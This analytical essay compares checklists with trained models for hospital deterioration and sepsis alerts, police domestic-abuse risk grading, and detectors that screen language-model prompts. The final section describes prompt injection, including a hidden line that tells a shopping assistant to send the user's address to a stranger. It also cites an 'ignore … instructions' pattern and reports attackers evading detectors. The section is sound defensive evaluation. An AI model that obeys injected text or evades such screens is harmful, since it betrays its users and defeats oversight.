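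A score can also give a longer lead time because it flags patients more readily. At moderate risk, NEWS gave 31 hours of warning and eCART gave 22, but NEWS flagged 41,540 more patients. Nobody knows the ideal lead time. Earlier research suggests that patients may do better if they reach intensive care within four to six hours of meeting criteria for deterioration, so a warning a day ahead may add little if staff can't yet see what to do.

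### Ties to eCART, and results from other hospitals

The comparison was not independent of eCART, since four of its nine authors also wrote the paper on eCARTv5's development and the listed affiliations include AgileMD, which obtained FDA clearance for eCART. The comparison used the outcome eCARTv5 was trained to predict, which gives a model an advantage over scores built for other purposes. The researchers calculated eCART and NEWS afterwards from stored records, while the Rothman and Epic scores had run live, where staff could see and act on them.

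The difference between live and stored data probably explains little of eCART's lead. Churpek and colleagues calculated eCARTv5 for 162,335 hospital stays and found an AUC of 0.817 with live data and 0.825 with stored data. That difference of 0.008 is much smaller than eCART's lead of 0.066 over NEWS in the Yale comparison.

Churpek and colleagues also tested eCARTv5 prospectively on 205,946 admissions to 21 hospitals in 2023 and 2024. Its AUC was 0.828, against 0.767 for NEWS and 0.709 for MEWS. In the larger retrospective test, eCARTv5 outperformed NEWS in every age, sex, race and illness group. The 21 hospitals were in Florida, Wisconsin, Connecticut and Rhode Island, and Yale's review board approved the study, so it probably shares patients with the Yale comparison. The study supports the result in more hospitals but doesn't replace a test by people with no stake in the product.

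An older version, eCARTv2, is a logistic regression and did much worse. Its prospective AUC of 0.768 was nearly the same as that of NEWS. In one of the three health systems in the retrospective data, it fell well behind, at 0.754 to 0.808. In another, it scored 0.812, slightly better than the newer eCARTv5 at 0.807. A hospital therefore can't assume that a model that does better on average will do better on its own wards.

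The ranking of NEWS above the Epic index is less certain. The Yale comparison cites three other academic studies of the index, from Minnesota, Michigan and Vanderbilt. All three found lower AUCs for the index than the Yale study did, but the index appeared to outperform NEWS in the Michigan and Vanderbilt studies. The three studies used different outcomes and time windows. Vanderbilt's outcome included calls to the emergency team. Clinicians may have made some of those calls because they had seen a high Epic score, which would have favoured the index.

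*Comparison of early warning scores for predicting clinical deterioration and infection* reports an AUC on maternity wards of 0.86 for an earlier random-forest version of eCART and 0.72 for NEWS, though only 43 of 19,611 patients died or went to intensive care. At a specificity of about 97%, eCART flagged 41% of the observations that preceded a deterioration and NEWS flagged 34%, which gives eCART an advantage of about 0.035 in balanced accuracy. For predicting a new infection, which eCART was not built to do, heart rate alone had an AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.77 for eCART. Some of eCART's developers took part in this study too.

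### Better scores and patients' survival

A more accurate alert benefits patients only if staff respond to it and the response helps, and there is less evidence on this than on accuracy. Multicentre studies linked the introduction of an earlier version of eCART, and of a learned score at the health provider Kaiser Permanente, with fewer deaths among high-risk patients. With eCART, staff also moved patients to intensive care sooner and checked vital signs more often. The Kaiser study didn't show a similar change in care. In a small Stanford study of the Epic index, patients above the alert threshold seemed less likely to need emergency escalation than patients below it.

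These studies don't show that replacing NEWS with a score that ranks patients' risk more accurately saves lives. The version of eCART linked to fewer deaths appears to have been the logistic regression, which ranked patients only slightly better than NEWS in later tests. If the alerts did save lives, the reason may be the routine that hospitals built around them, and a hospital could build the same routine around NEWS. Churpek and colleagues say that eCARTv5's effect on patient care still needs study.

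### Sepsis checklists and Epic's model

For sepsis, the traditional rivals to software are checklists. *Application of the Sepsis-3 Consensus Criteria in a Geriatric Acute Care Unit* lists the four criteria for systemic inflammatory response syndrome (SIRS), and two or more make a patient positive:

- temperature above 38°C or below 36°C
- heart rate above 90
- breathing rate above 20, or low carbon dioxide in the blood
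- white-cell count above 12,000 or below 4,000 per cubic millimetre

*Management of Sepsis and Septic Shock* lists three items in the quick Sepsis-related Organ Failure Assessment (qSOFA): altered mental state, systolic pressure of 100 mmHg or less, and a breathing rate of 22 or more breaths per minute. A patient who meets at least two is flagged. The New South Wales patient meets the SIRS threshold on heart rate and breathing rate but scores only one on qSOFA.

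Epic released its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model was a penalised logistic regression that recalculated each patient's score every 15 minutes from vital signs, laboratory results, other illnesses, medication and procedures. *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, gives Epic's own accuracy figures as 76% to 83%.

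In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations in Michigan and found an AUC of only 0.63. The model raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations and missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases. These counts give a sensitivity of 33%, a specificity of 83% and a balanced accuracy of 0.58. In only 183 of the 843 cases it caught had the patient not received antibiotics in time.

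The definition of sepsis explains some of the gap with Epic's figures. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the study team says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on billing codes, which are imprecise about when sepsis began. The model also did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several conditions, Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

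### Alerts that follow the doctor's own action

Epic's first model used antibiotic orders as an input. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 2:00 p.m. and orders antibiotics. At 2:15 the model recalculates the patient's score, and the order pushes it over the threshold for an alert. The patient meets the formal definition of sepsis at 5:00. A study that counts any alert before 5:00 as a correct prediction would give the model credit for almost three hours of warning, although the doctor had already acted.

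In *Sepsis Prediction Model for Determining Sepsis vs SIRS, qSOFA, and SOFA*, Schertz, Lenoir and colleagues (2023) studied 60,507 admissions to five North Carolina hospitals. They set "time zero" at 15 minutes before a clinician first ordered antibiotics or a blood culture, so that the order could not affect the score. They counted SOFA, the fuller organ-failure score that qSOFA simplifies, as positive once it rose by two points.

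| Method | Sensitivity over whole stay, % | Specificity, % | BA | Sepsis cases flagged by time zero, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic model, 8 or more | 85 | 73 | 0.79 | 19.7 |
| qSOFA, 2 of 3 | 83 | 69 | 0.76 | 24.8 |
| SOFA, rise of 2 | 97 | 43 | 0.70 | 37.3 |
| SIRS, 2 of 4 | 95 | 42 | 0.68 | 43.3 |

The last column leaves out sepsis from COVID-19. The Epic model has the highest BA and the fewest early flags. Among the cases it flagged, the median alert came 68 minutes after time zero, compared with 7 minutes for SIRS. If only flags by time zero count as detections, the Epic model's BA falls to about 0.46 and qSOFA's to 0.47. All four methods then fall below 0.5, partly because false alarms in patients without sepsis are still counted over their whole stay.

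SIRS had an advantage on timing. At four of the five hospitals, a positive SIRS score already triggered an alert in the emergency department. If that alert prompted a doctor to order a blood culture, SIRS would automatically come before the order. SIRS also flagged 58% of patients without sepsis, and a rule that flags so many people will often be early.

Removing antibiotic orders from the inputs doesn't solve the problem, because a test result can also reveal that somebody was worried. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a study in which Epic's model did no better than chance when it used only data from before patients with sepsis had received treatments or tests.

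The same leak could affect eCART. Churpek and colleagues note that doctors tend to order blood gas and lactate tests only for patients who are actively getting worse, so they let those results expire after 24 hours. Transfer to intensive care, which makes up most of the outcome, is also a doctor's decision. Some of eCART's lead over NEWS could therefore come from detecting that doctors are already concerned. The Yale researchers acknowledge they don't know whether the scores detect deterioration that clinicians have missed.

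### The second Epic sepsis model

Epic replaced the regression with boosted trees in 2022 and let hospitals tune the new model to their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four American health systems, all of which had tuned it. The new model's AUCs ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. Counting only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture lowered the new model's AUC by only 0.01 to 0.03.

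At a sensitivity of 60%, specificity ranged from 83% to 96%, so balanced accuracy was about 0.72 to 0.78. Between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. These figures exclude patients who met the sepsis definition within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was available, because Epic considers the score unreliable then. In Michigan, this removed 30.1% of sepsis cases. Counting them as misses lowers sensitivity there from 60% to 42%.

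Wong and colleagues say that the new Epic model outperforms SIRS, SOFA and qSOFA, but they cite Schertz and colleagues, who tested the old model. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the new model with any hand-calculated score on the same patients. NEWS would be a sensible score to compare it with. In Chinese emergency data, *NEWS, SIRS and qSOFA criteria for predicting sepsis* found AUCs of 0.74 for NEWS, 0.71 for SIRS and 0.64 for qSOFA, though NEWS and SIRS tied at 0.69 in a second dataset. *Performance of the National Early Warning Score 2 for diagnosing bacterial sepsis* found no clear difference between NEWS2 (0.75) and qSOFA (0.73), but it had only 120 patients. These AUCs are lower than the new Epic model's, but the patients and the definitions of sepsis differ too much for a fair comparison.

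The evaluation method can also make a model that updates every 15 minutes look more accurate than it is. The preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) evaluated an untuned version of the new model in two ways on the same 31,951 hospitalisations. The usual method, which gave an AUC of 0.86, uses one score per patient, the highest in the eight hours before sepsis or, for patients without sepsis, the highest of the whole stay. But this method ignores false alarms more than eight hours before sepsis, and patients without sepsis stayed a median of only 4.7 hours, which left little time for false alarms.

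Tuttle and colleagues then tested whether each hourly score predicted sepsis within the next eight hours. The average AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each correct one. When they silenced repeat alerts for eight hours, as many hospitals do to spare their staff, the AUC fell to 0.53, because an early false alarm could silence a later correct alert. Wong and colleagues found a smaller drop, to between 0.75 and 0.86, when they scored individual predictions over a four-hour window. The hospitals in Wong's study had tuned the model, and Tuttle and colleagues calculated a separate AUC for each hour since admission, so the model couldn't raise its AUC by giving higher scores soon after arrival, when sepsis is more common. The AUC of a hand-calculated score could also fall if the score were repeated through the day, so the fall to 0.62 doesn't show that NEWS or SIRS would have done better.

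## A police questionnaire against models trained on police records in domestic abuse

eCART had both more inputs than NEWS and a more flexible formula, so the hospital comparisons can't show which of the two produced its lead. Studies of British police come closer to separating them. They compare officers' predictions of repeat domestic violence with models fitted to the officers' own questionnaire, to police records, and to both.

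### Twenty-seven questions and a grade

Most police forces in England and Wales use a questionnaire called DASH (Domestic Abuse, Stalking, Harassment and Honour-Based Violence). An officer who attends a call asks the victim 27 questions and records each answer as yes, no or not known. The questions cover topics such as injury, fear, recent separation, pregnancy, strangulation, weapons and the abuser's criminal history.

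The officer then grades the case as standard, medium or high risk. A high grade means serious harm could happen at any time. The guidance suggests a high grade at 14 or more yes answers but leaves the decision to the officer's judgement (Turner, Medina and Brown, 2019, *Dashing Hopes?*). In some forces a specialist sets or checks the grade. A high grade sends the case to a panel of local agencies, which plans how to protect the victim and manage the abuser. Victims in lower-graded cases get much less help.

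The 14-yes threshold is a checklist with M = 14 and N = 27, but the published comparisons test the officers' grades instead. In Greater Manchester the average form had 4.9 yeses, but officers graded 9% of cases as high risk, so many of those grades probably came from judgement rather than the count.

### 165,064 calls in Greater Manchester

*Comparing Conventional and Machine-Learning Approaches to Risk Assessment in Domestic Abuse Cases* (Grogger, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) covers 165,064 calls to Greater Manchester Police between April 2014 and July 2018, all involving a man and a woman who were partners or former partners. A call counts as unsafe if police recorded violence with injury or a sexual offence between the same two people within the next year, which happened after 11.8% of calls. The injury could be as minor as a graze. Grievous bodily harm, the most serious kind of assault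 in the data, made up about 1% of cases, which was too few to predict.

The researchers fitted logistic regressions and random forests on 90% of the couples and tested them on 16,203 calls from the other 10%. One set of inputs was the questionnaire answers (Manchester adds a 28th question, about any other relevant information) plus the officer's grade. A second was 20 variables from police records, mostly counts of calls, crimes and violence over the past two years for the couple, the perpetrator and the victim. A third combined the two.

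The table shows the results when the researchers set each model to flag roughly as many calls as the officers did. The percentages and balanced accuracies (BA) come from the published counts.

| Method | Calls flagged, % | Sensitivity, % | Specificity, % | Correct flags, % | BA | BA minus officers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officers' high grades | 8.5 | 11.2 | 91.8 | 15.6 | 0.515 | – |
| Regression, answers and grade | 7.6 | 15.5 | 93.4 | 24.0 | 0.545 | +0.029 |
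| Forest, answers and grade | 6.4 | 12.7 | 94.4 | 23.4 | 0.535 | +0.020 |
| Regression, records | 8.2 | 23.5 | 93.8 | 33.8 | 0.587 | +0.071 |
| Forest, records | 8.6 | 23.8 | 93.5 | 32.9 | 0.586 | +0.071 |
| Regression, everything | 8.3 | 25.2 | 94.0 | 36.1 | 0.596 | +0.081 |
| Forest, everything | 8.3 | 23.5 | 93.8 | 33.6 | 0.586 | +0.071 |

The officers' risk grades were barely better than chance. Of the 1,917 test calls that preceded violence, officers had graded 215 as high risk, while the regression trained on police records flagged 450 with fewer false alarms. None of the methods performs well, and at this flag rate even the best regression misses three quarters of the calls that preceded violence.

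### Ten false alarms for each miss

At a prevalence of 11.8%, one miss lowers balanced accuracy as much as about 7.5 false alarms. Grogger and colleagues did not claim to know the right ratio, but they thought a miss was clearly worse than a false alarm, since someone left without protection may be attacked. So they retrained the models at "cost ratios" of 5, 10 and 15 to 1 by leaving some of the safe calls out of the training data.

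These ratios compare total false alarms with total misses, so they are not quite the weights used for net benefit. The researchers adjusted each model until it made about ten false alarms for every miss. At that setting, the regression on the questionnaire flagged 49% of all calls, missed 635 unsafe ones and raised 6,683 false alarms. Grogger and colleagues calculate that a similar forest would have missed about 2,465 fewer unsafe calls a year than the officers did. Most of that improvement comes from flagging about six times as many calls, which would also raise roughly 13,000 more false alarms a year.

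If a miss is as bad as ten false alarms, net catches per 1,000 calls are 6 for the officers, 38 for the regression on answers, 44 for the regression on records and 47 for the regression on everything. Flagging every call would score 30. With that weighting, the officers' main problem was that they gave too few high grades, which a force could partly fix without any model.

### Better inputs and better combination

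When the flag rates are about equal, most of the models' lead comes from the records. Fitting a regression to the answers instead of relying on the officer's judgement raises BA by 0.029, and adding the records raises it by another 0.051. Starting with the records alone raises BA by 0.071, and adding the questionnaire then raises it by only 0.009 more with a regression and not at all with a forest.

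The 0.029 gain does not measure better combination alone, because the model had the officer's grade as an extra input. The officers, however, had seen the people involved. But the gain is probably real. Even if the officers and the regression never caught the same unsafe call, the 95% interval would run from about 0.017 to 0.041. Allowing for repeated calls from the same couple would make it somewhat wider.

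A formula can use the answers better partly because the questions overlap. Grogger and colleagues found that a yes to any single question was associated with a higher risk of violence. But once the regression took the other answers into account, a yes lowered the estimated risk for several questions, including those about being very frightened, being stalked and conflict over contact with children. A count that gives every yes one point can't adjust for this overlap, and an officer would find it hard to do in their head.

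Turner, Medina and Brown found a smaller gain from combination in another large set of cases. They studied an unnamed metropolitan force and took each pair's first incident after at least two years without one, between 2013 and 2015. The outcome was a violent or sexual offence at least as serious as assault with injury, against the same victim within a year. It followed 5.6% of the 41,570 incidents between partners or former partners. The officers' grades had an AUC of 0.544 and a regression on the answers had 0.596. With the same share of cases graded high, sensitivity was 8.6% for the officers and 10.8% for the regression, and the false-alarm rates were almost identical, so BA rose by only about 0.01. (A table in the same paper puts the officers' sensitivity at 5.7%.)

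The officers seem to have based their grades on the victim's fear and whether the abuse was getting worse, but the abuser's criminal history and problems with drugs, alcohol or mental health were better predictors. No single question predicted much. The regression kept only 12 of the 27 questions and did about as well as one that used all 27.

More complex models did no better than the regression. Turner and colleagues tried eight kinds, and only gradient boosting matched it. Their follow-up, *Predicting Domestic Abuse (Fairly) and Police Risk Assessment* (Turner, Brown and Medina-Ariza, 2022), added police records, details of the incident and neighbourhood statistics for about 84,000 pairs in a large metropolitan force. For partner violence, a regularised logistic regression reached an AUC of 0.748, boosting 0.743 and a random forest 0.722, compared with 0.567 for the officers' grades. Removing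 everything connected with DASH lowered the regression's AUC by 0.0001.

The follow-up also claims that the model found 5.2 times as many high-risk victims of partner violence as the officers did, which is probably too high. The officers graded 4.2% of cases as high risk, but their published error rates imply that they flagged only about 2%. The averages and their spread across repeated tests are consistent with the statistical stand-in for the officers' grades having flagged nobody in about half of the tests. In the other half, the officers would have caught roughly 7.4% of unsafe cases and the model 19.1%, or about 2.6 times as many. That is much closer to the ratio of 2.1 in Manchester.

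### Counting previous calls

Neither research team tested a short checklist built on the records, the obvious alternative to their models. But Grogger and colleagues publish the rate of later violence by call number, so one can calculate how well a rule using only that number would have performed. The rate was 6.7% after a couple's first call, 13.4% after the third, and 28.8% from the eighth onwards.

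| Rule or model | Calls flagged, % | Sensitivity, % | Specificity, % | BA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eighth call or later | 9 | 21 | 93 | 0.57 |
| Regression on records, strict setting | 8 | 23 | 94 | 0.59 |
| Third call or later | 37 | 58 | 66 | 0.62 |
| Regression on records, 5:1 setting | 32 | 56 | 71 | 0.64 |
| Regression on answers and grade, 5:1 setting | 36 | 53 | 67 | 0.60 |

At the strict setting, counting calls achieves nearly four fifths of the record-based regression's improvement over the officers. It also outperforms the regression that uses 28 questionnaire answers and the officer's grade. The comparison is slightly rough because the results for counting calls cover the whole data set, while those for the regressions cover only the test calls. However, the counting rule has no fitted weights, so it has little scope to overfit.

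DASH therefore loses here mainly because of what is on the list. A checklist with two or three items from the records, such as the number of previous calls and the time since the abuser's last incident, might come very close to the regression. (The time since the last incident was the strongest predictor in the 2022 study.)

A call count can never flag a first call, and about a quarter of the calls that preceded violence were first calls. A good questionnaire would be most valuable in these cases, because the police may have few records on the couple.

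### Blank and mistaken answers

Bad data on the forms is a third possible explanation for the officers' poor results. In Manchester, about 10% of forms had no answers, and the average form had 5.2 unanswered questions. In the 2019 study, 19% of otherwise usable forms had "not known" for every question, and the researchers left these forms out of the models.

Turner and colleagues could check answers to the question about the abuser's criminal history against police records. The abuser had a record in 92% of cases where the answer was yes, 52% where it was no, and 76% where it was "not known". The police could have looked up the history, and policy already required them to.

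Better inputs and better measurement therefore partly overlap, because the records add some correct answers to questions already on the form. Preliminary work by the same team suggested that a more accurate measure of criminal history improved prediction significantly. Blank forms seem to matter less. When Grogger and colleagues retrained their models without them, the results hardly changed.

No study has tested how well DASH would work if officers filled it in carefully, but there are hints that it would do better. In the 2019 study, some officers collected more predictive answers than others. Forces also use the grades very differently. A 2014 inspection found that, of the 28 forces with data, ten graded fewer than 10% of cases as high risk and three graded more than 80%.

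Spanish police have used a national system called VioGén since 2007. Officers contact victims again to reassess their risk, and do so sooner when the last assessed risk was higher. Turner, Brown and Medina-Ariza report that in their unpublished modelling of Spanish police data, the VioGén questionnaire performed much better than DASH. Pregnancy was the most useful variable in that modelling, and DASH also includes a question about it. They suspect that training and interview conditions account for much of the difference, although the data and populations also differ.

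### Unreported abuse and prevented violence

All of these studies count only violence that reaches the police. Turner and colleagues cite 2018 survey figures in which 79% of victims did not report the abuse. Counting only reported violence favours the records over the questionnaire, because past and future calls both depend on whether somebody is willing to ring the police. If a victim has stopped calling because the abuser controls her phone, the record-based model will probably rate her as safer, and the lack of new calls will seem to confirm that rating. The outcome measure also leaves out controlling behaviour without recorded violence, which some DASH questions were meant to detect.

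As with the hospital alerts, a correct high grade can look like a false alarm if the protection that follows prevents another attack. Grogger and colleagues retrained their models without the high-grade calls and got similar results, but that can't show how many attacks the high grades prevented. When Turner and colleagues added charges and other police disposals to the officers' grades, the AUC rose only from 0.544 to 0.545.

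In the Manchester data, violence followed 15.6% of high grades and 33.8% of the record-based regression's flags. The officers were right as often as that regression only if protection prevented at least 54% of the violence that would otherwise have followed a high grade, which seems unlikely given the weak evidence that the panels reduce violence. They matched the regression on the questionnaire answers only if protection prevented at least 35%. This is therefore a weaker objection to the case for better inputs than to the case for better combination.

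### British practice in 2025 and 2026

In August 2025 Jess Phillips, then the safeguarding minister, admitted that DASH "doesn't work", according to the BBC's *Domestic abuse screening tool doesn't work, minister says*. It was still in use, and she said authorities had to make the best of it until something better was found. The New Statesman (2025) reports that the government decided in July to examine risk assessment, then gave the job to the charity that built DASH. The Home Office insisted the project was not a formal review of DASH.

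Some forces use a different questionnaire, the Domestic Abuse Risk Assessment. The larger change so far has been to add specialists who review cases and risk assessments. The Home Office's *Domestic abuse specialists embedded in 12 more 999 control rooms* (2026) says they will work in the emergency control rooms of 17 forces, and of every force in England and Wales by 2029.

A second review needs staff, and at least one force plans to use software to decide which cases those staff see first. Inspectors found that about 8,000 reports to Devon and Cornwall Police from late 2025 had not had a specialist review. Ivybridge Today's *Police improve domestic abuse review process* reports that the force is developing the software and intends to run it on the backlog. The article doesn't say which inputs the software uses or whether anyone has compared it with a simple count of previous calls.

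The records may also improve. Since 5 October 2026, courts have had to state when an offence involved domestic abuse, according to a government announcement in The St Kitts Nevis Observer, *Domestic Abusers To Be Marked And Tracked In Boost To Victims’ Safety*. The resulting flag will appear on police systems, where officers could use it directly or as an input to a checklist or model.

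## Word patterns against trained detectors for screening language-model prompts

Companies that run chatbots and AI agents often screen text before a language model acts on it. Some screens look for requests for harmful output, such as instructions for making a weapon. Others look for prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email, to make it do something its user never asked for. A shopping assistant might read a product page with a hidden line telling it to send the user's address to a stranger. (Rules that limit what an agent may do, whatever it has read, are a separate defence.)

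An attacker can also reword a text until the screen lets it through, whereas a patient's breathing rate doesn't change to get past an early warning score. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, cites research in which attackers got past twelve recent defences by adapting to them. None of the studies below tested such attackers, so the detection rates they report are probably higher than a screen would achieve against a determined one.

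### Five kinds of detector

The simplest detector is a list of hand-written patterns, such as "ignore" followed closely by "instructions". It normally flags any text that matches at least one pattern, so it is a checklist with M = 1.

Logistic regression can classify texts by their word counts. A program counts the words in each text, usually giving rare words more influence, and fits a weight to each word from labelled examples. Counts of single words ignore word order, but the program can also count pairs of neighbouring words.

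Developers make small fine-tuned models by training a general language model further on labelled attacks. Examples are a detector from the security company ProtectAI and Meta's Prompt-Guard-86M, which has 86 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Large guard models, such as Meta's Llama Guard, work in a similar way but have a billion parameters or more. A developer can also skip the training and instruct a general-purpose language model to act as a judge.

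The last kind, a probe, uses activations, the numbers that a language model calculates internally as it processes a text. The probe is usually just a logistic regression on those numbers. It adds little computation because the model has to process the text anyway, but the developer needs access to the model's internals. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic uses probes to check for injections in many of its products.

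### Six detectors on retrieved documents

Some assistants fetch documents that seem relevant before answering a question. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (Rai, 2026) compared six ways of screening those documents for attacks. One language model wrote and labelled the questions and documents, and a larger one relabelled them without seeing the first labels. The test used 659 documents on which the two models agreed. Of these, 311 contained an attack, 342 were safe and six were ambiguous.

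The balanced accuracies (BA) below are calculated from the published rates. The last column comes from a separate test on matched pairs of documents.

| Detector | Sensitivity, % | False-alarm rate, % | BA | BA minus patterns | Pairs with both documents right, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written patterns | 68.8 | 12.9 | 0.78 | – | 17.5 |
| ProtectAI | 88.8 | 7.0 | 0.91 | +0.13 | 54.2 |
| Prompt-Guard-86M | 90.0 | 69.0 | 0.61 | −0.17 | 9.2 |
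| Llama Guard 3 1B | 43.7 | 45.9 | 0.49 | −0.29 | 26.7 |
| Small general model, untuned | 11.6 | 5.9 | 0.53 | −0.25 | 11.7 |
| Same model, tuned by Rai | 99.4 | 2.6 | 0.98 | +0.20 | 75.0 |

In a test where nearly half the documents contain attacks, Prompt-Guard-86M catches 66 more attacks than the word patterns but raises 192 more false alarms, or about three per extra catch. If one document in 100 contained an attack, the detector would raise about 260 more false alarms per extra catch. Rai attributes the false alarms to the many instructions that ordinary documents give their readers, such as the steps in a manual, which Prompt-Guard-86M misclassifies as attacks. The result may not apply to its successor, Prompt Guard 2, which flagged only 0.4% of harmless texts in Fomin's tests.

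False alarms matter even for the best detector in the table. Rai cites a survey of 1.2 billion web addresses, which found confirmed injections on 11,700 pages, or about one in 100,000. At that rate, the tuned model would raise roughly 2,700 false alarms for each page it correctly flagged. This is one reason companies run a fast screen first and send only what it flags to a slower check.

Rai built the winning model and trained it on documents from the same generator as the test documents. The exact wording mostly differed, but the attack templates recurred. The other trained detectors were not trained on these documents. Rai also designed the winning model to read the user's question together with the document, so that it could tell whether an instruction fitted the request, but hiding the question lowered BA only from 0.98 to 0.97. Most of the model's lead over ProtectAI therefore probably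 comes from training on similar documents.

The tuned model did badly when Rai tested it on a different kind of attack, 300 documents that contained invented facts but no instructions. It flagged two, while the untuned version flagged about 43 and the word patterns flagged none. Rai reasonably points out that the tuned model was built to find instructions, but training had made it worse at detecting invented facts.

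The matched pairs test whether a detector can recognise the same sentence as legitimate in one document and as an attack in another. Half of these documents are safe, so accuracy equals balanced accuracy (BA). Accuracy was 0.59 for the patterns, 0.77 for ProtectAI and 0.88 for the tuned model. These figures are less reliable than the main results because the second labelling model assigned a different label to at least one document in about half of the 120 pairs. Rai kept the original labels, arguing that the way the pairs were written made them correct.

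### Pattern lists that catch 69% and 14%

Corll (2026), in *The Mirror Design Pattern*, found that a list of 75 hand-written patterns caught only 14.1% of attacks, although 99.2% of its flags were correct. Even with no false alarms, the list's balanced accuracy could not exceed (0.141 + 1) / 2, or 0.57, compared with 0.78 for Rai's patterns.

Corll's own trained detector caught 238 of 248 attacks and raised 31 false alarms on 276 harmless texts, for a balanced accuracy of 0.92. The smallest version of Prompt Guard 2 caught 110 attacks with 14 false alarms, for a balanced accuracy of 0.70. Corll ran Prompt Guard 2 at its default threshold, and a lower one might have narrowed the gap.

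The published figures for the patterns can't come from those 524 texts. Catching 14.1% of the 248 attacks would give 35 correct flags. Precision would then be 100% with no false alarms and 97.2% with one. A precision of 99.2% requires at least 117 correct flags, so Corll probably scored the patterns on a larger set. The upper limit of 0.57 still holds because it depends only on sensitivity.

Differences between the attacks could help explain why the two pattern lists did so differently. Rai's attacks came from a language model that used a limited set of techniques, often with stock phrases that are easy to anticipate. Corll's attacks came from public sources in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, and include role-play and text disguised by odd spacing or encoding, which a fixed phrase can easily miss. Language is probably only part of the explanation, because about three quarters of the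 attacks in Corll's training data are in English.

The two lists also seem set up for different purposes. Rai's patterns flagged 12.9% of safe documents, while Corll's almost never flagged a harmless text. Corll uses those patterns in a later layer of a larger system to detect known attack templates.

The sensitivity of trained detectors varies just as much from test to test. ProtectAI's detector caught 89% of the attacks in Rai's documents, 48% in an earlier test by Corll, and 8% of the injections hidden in emails, tool outputs and similar material in Fomin's collection. A single sensitivity figure for either kind of detector is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the attacks used to measure it.

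### A trained detector that still matches text

Corll's winning detector is a simple text matcher. It has up to 15,000 yes-or-no items, each recording whether the text contains a particular sequence of three to five characters. Each item has a weight fitted to 5,000 examples, and the detector adds up the weights of the sequences it finds, much like a weighted score with unrounded weights. Its lead of at least 0.35 in BA over the hand-written patterns therefore shows the value of fitting to data, and doesn't require understanding what a sentence means.

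Corll put much of his effort into the examples. For each type of attack in each language, he paired attacks with harmless texts of similar topic, format and length. Otherwise the program might learn that, say, long texts in Russian are attacks. In an earlier version, training on matched examples gave an F1 of 0.837, compared with 0.788 for unmatched ones.

The detector is also fast, averaging 0.32 milliseconds per text, compared with 109 for Prompt Guard 2 on the same machine. Rai's tuned model needed about 300 to 400 milliseconds for a single request because it writes a short explanation before its verdict. Corll cites a similar system from 2025, *PromptScreen*, whose main component is a linear classifier on weighted word counts. *PromptScreen* reports good results on more than 30,000 prompts while running efficiently on an ordinary processor, without the graphics chips (GPUs) that larger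 models usually need.

Matching text can flag harmless documents that quote attacks. On 2,386 harmless documents about security, many of which quote or discuss attacks, Corll's trained detector flagged 51.9% and Prompt Guard 2 flagged 21.3%. Raising the threshold cut the rate for Corll's detector to 12.3%, but a higher threshold can also cause it to miss more attacks. Corll, who wrote both the patterns and the winning detector, is open about this failure.

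### Tests on datasets the detector has never seen

Rai and Corll each tested their detectors on texts from the same sources as the training texts. Fomin measured how much this inflates the results. He combined 18 public datasets, totaling 105,000 texts, and trained a probe on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta. The probe's AUC was 0.996 with the usual method, which tests on texts held back from every dataset. The AUC fell to 0.912 when he left one whole dataset out of training at a time and tested the probe on that dataset. For probes on three other language models, the AUC fell by 8 to 16.5 points.

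The gap probably arises because each dataset has its own style. Six of the datasets contain only attacks and five only harmless texts, so a detector can label those texts correctly by recognising their source. A separate classifier identified a text's source from the same activations with 89% accuracy. But the gap also appeared in datasets that mix both kinds. On one that is half attacks, accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1%. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, and none improved accuracy by more than 0.7 points.

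He also compared the probe with three other detectors, each time setting the probe's threshold to match the other detector's false-alarm rate. The table shows sensitivity for two kinds of attack.

| Rival and its false-alarm rate | Hidden injections: rival, % | Hidden injections: probe, % | Harmful requests: rival, % | Harmful requests: probe, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2, 0.4% | 37.3 | 20.5 | 36.7 | 45.8 |
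| Llama Guard 3 8B, 3.0% | 27.4 | 60.4 | 97.4 | 63.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B as judge, 4.4% | 7.1 | 64.9 | 85.8 | 67.0 |

When false-alarm rates are equal, the difference in balanced accuracy (BA) is half the difference in sensitivity. On hidden injections, the probe leads Llama Guard by 0.17 and the judge by 0.29, but it trails Prompt Guard 2 by 0.08. Fomin claims in his summary that the probe leads all three on these attacks, but his figures contradict this. On harmful requests, the probe trails Llama Guard by 0.17, as one might expect, since Llama Guard's makers trained it for that job. Fomin built the probe and works for Zenity, which sells security products for AI agents. He didn't test hand-written patterns or word counts.

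### The wording of a judge's instructions

A language model acting as a judge also has an operating point, but the developer sets it through the wording of its instructions and can't adjust it smoothly. Fomin tested the same judge with four different instructions, each on about 10,000 texts, a mix of hidden injections and harmless material.

| Instructions to the judge | Sensitivity, % | False-alarm rate, % | BA |
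|---|---|---|---|
| Basic request to classify the text | 11.0 | 1.4 | 0.55 |
| Mentions hidden injections by name | 23.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Includes three worked examples | 46.0 | 3.5 | 0.71 |
| Tells the model that it is a security analyst | 93.0 | 18.9 | 0.87 |
| (The probe, for comparison) | 68.2 | 3.4 | 0.82 |

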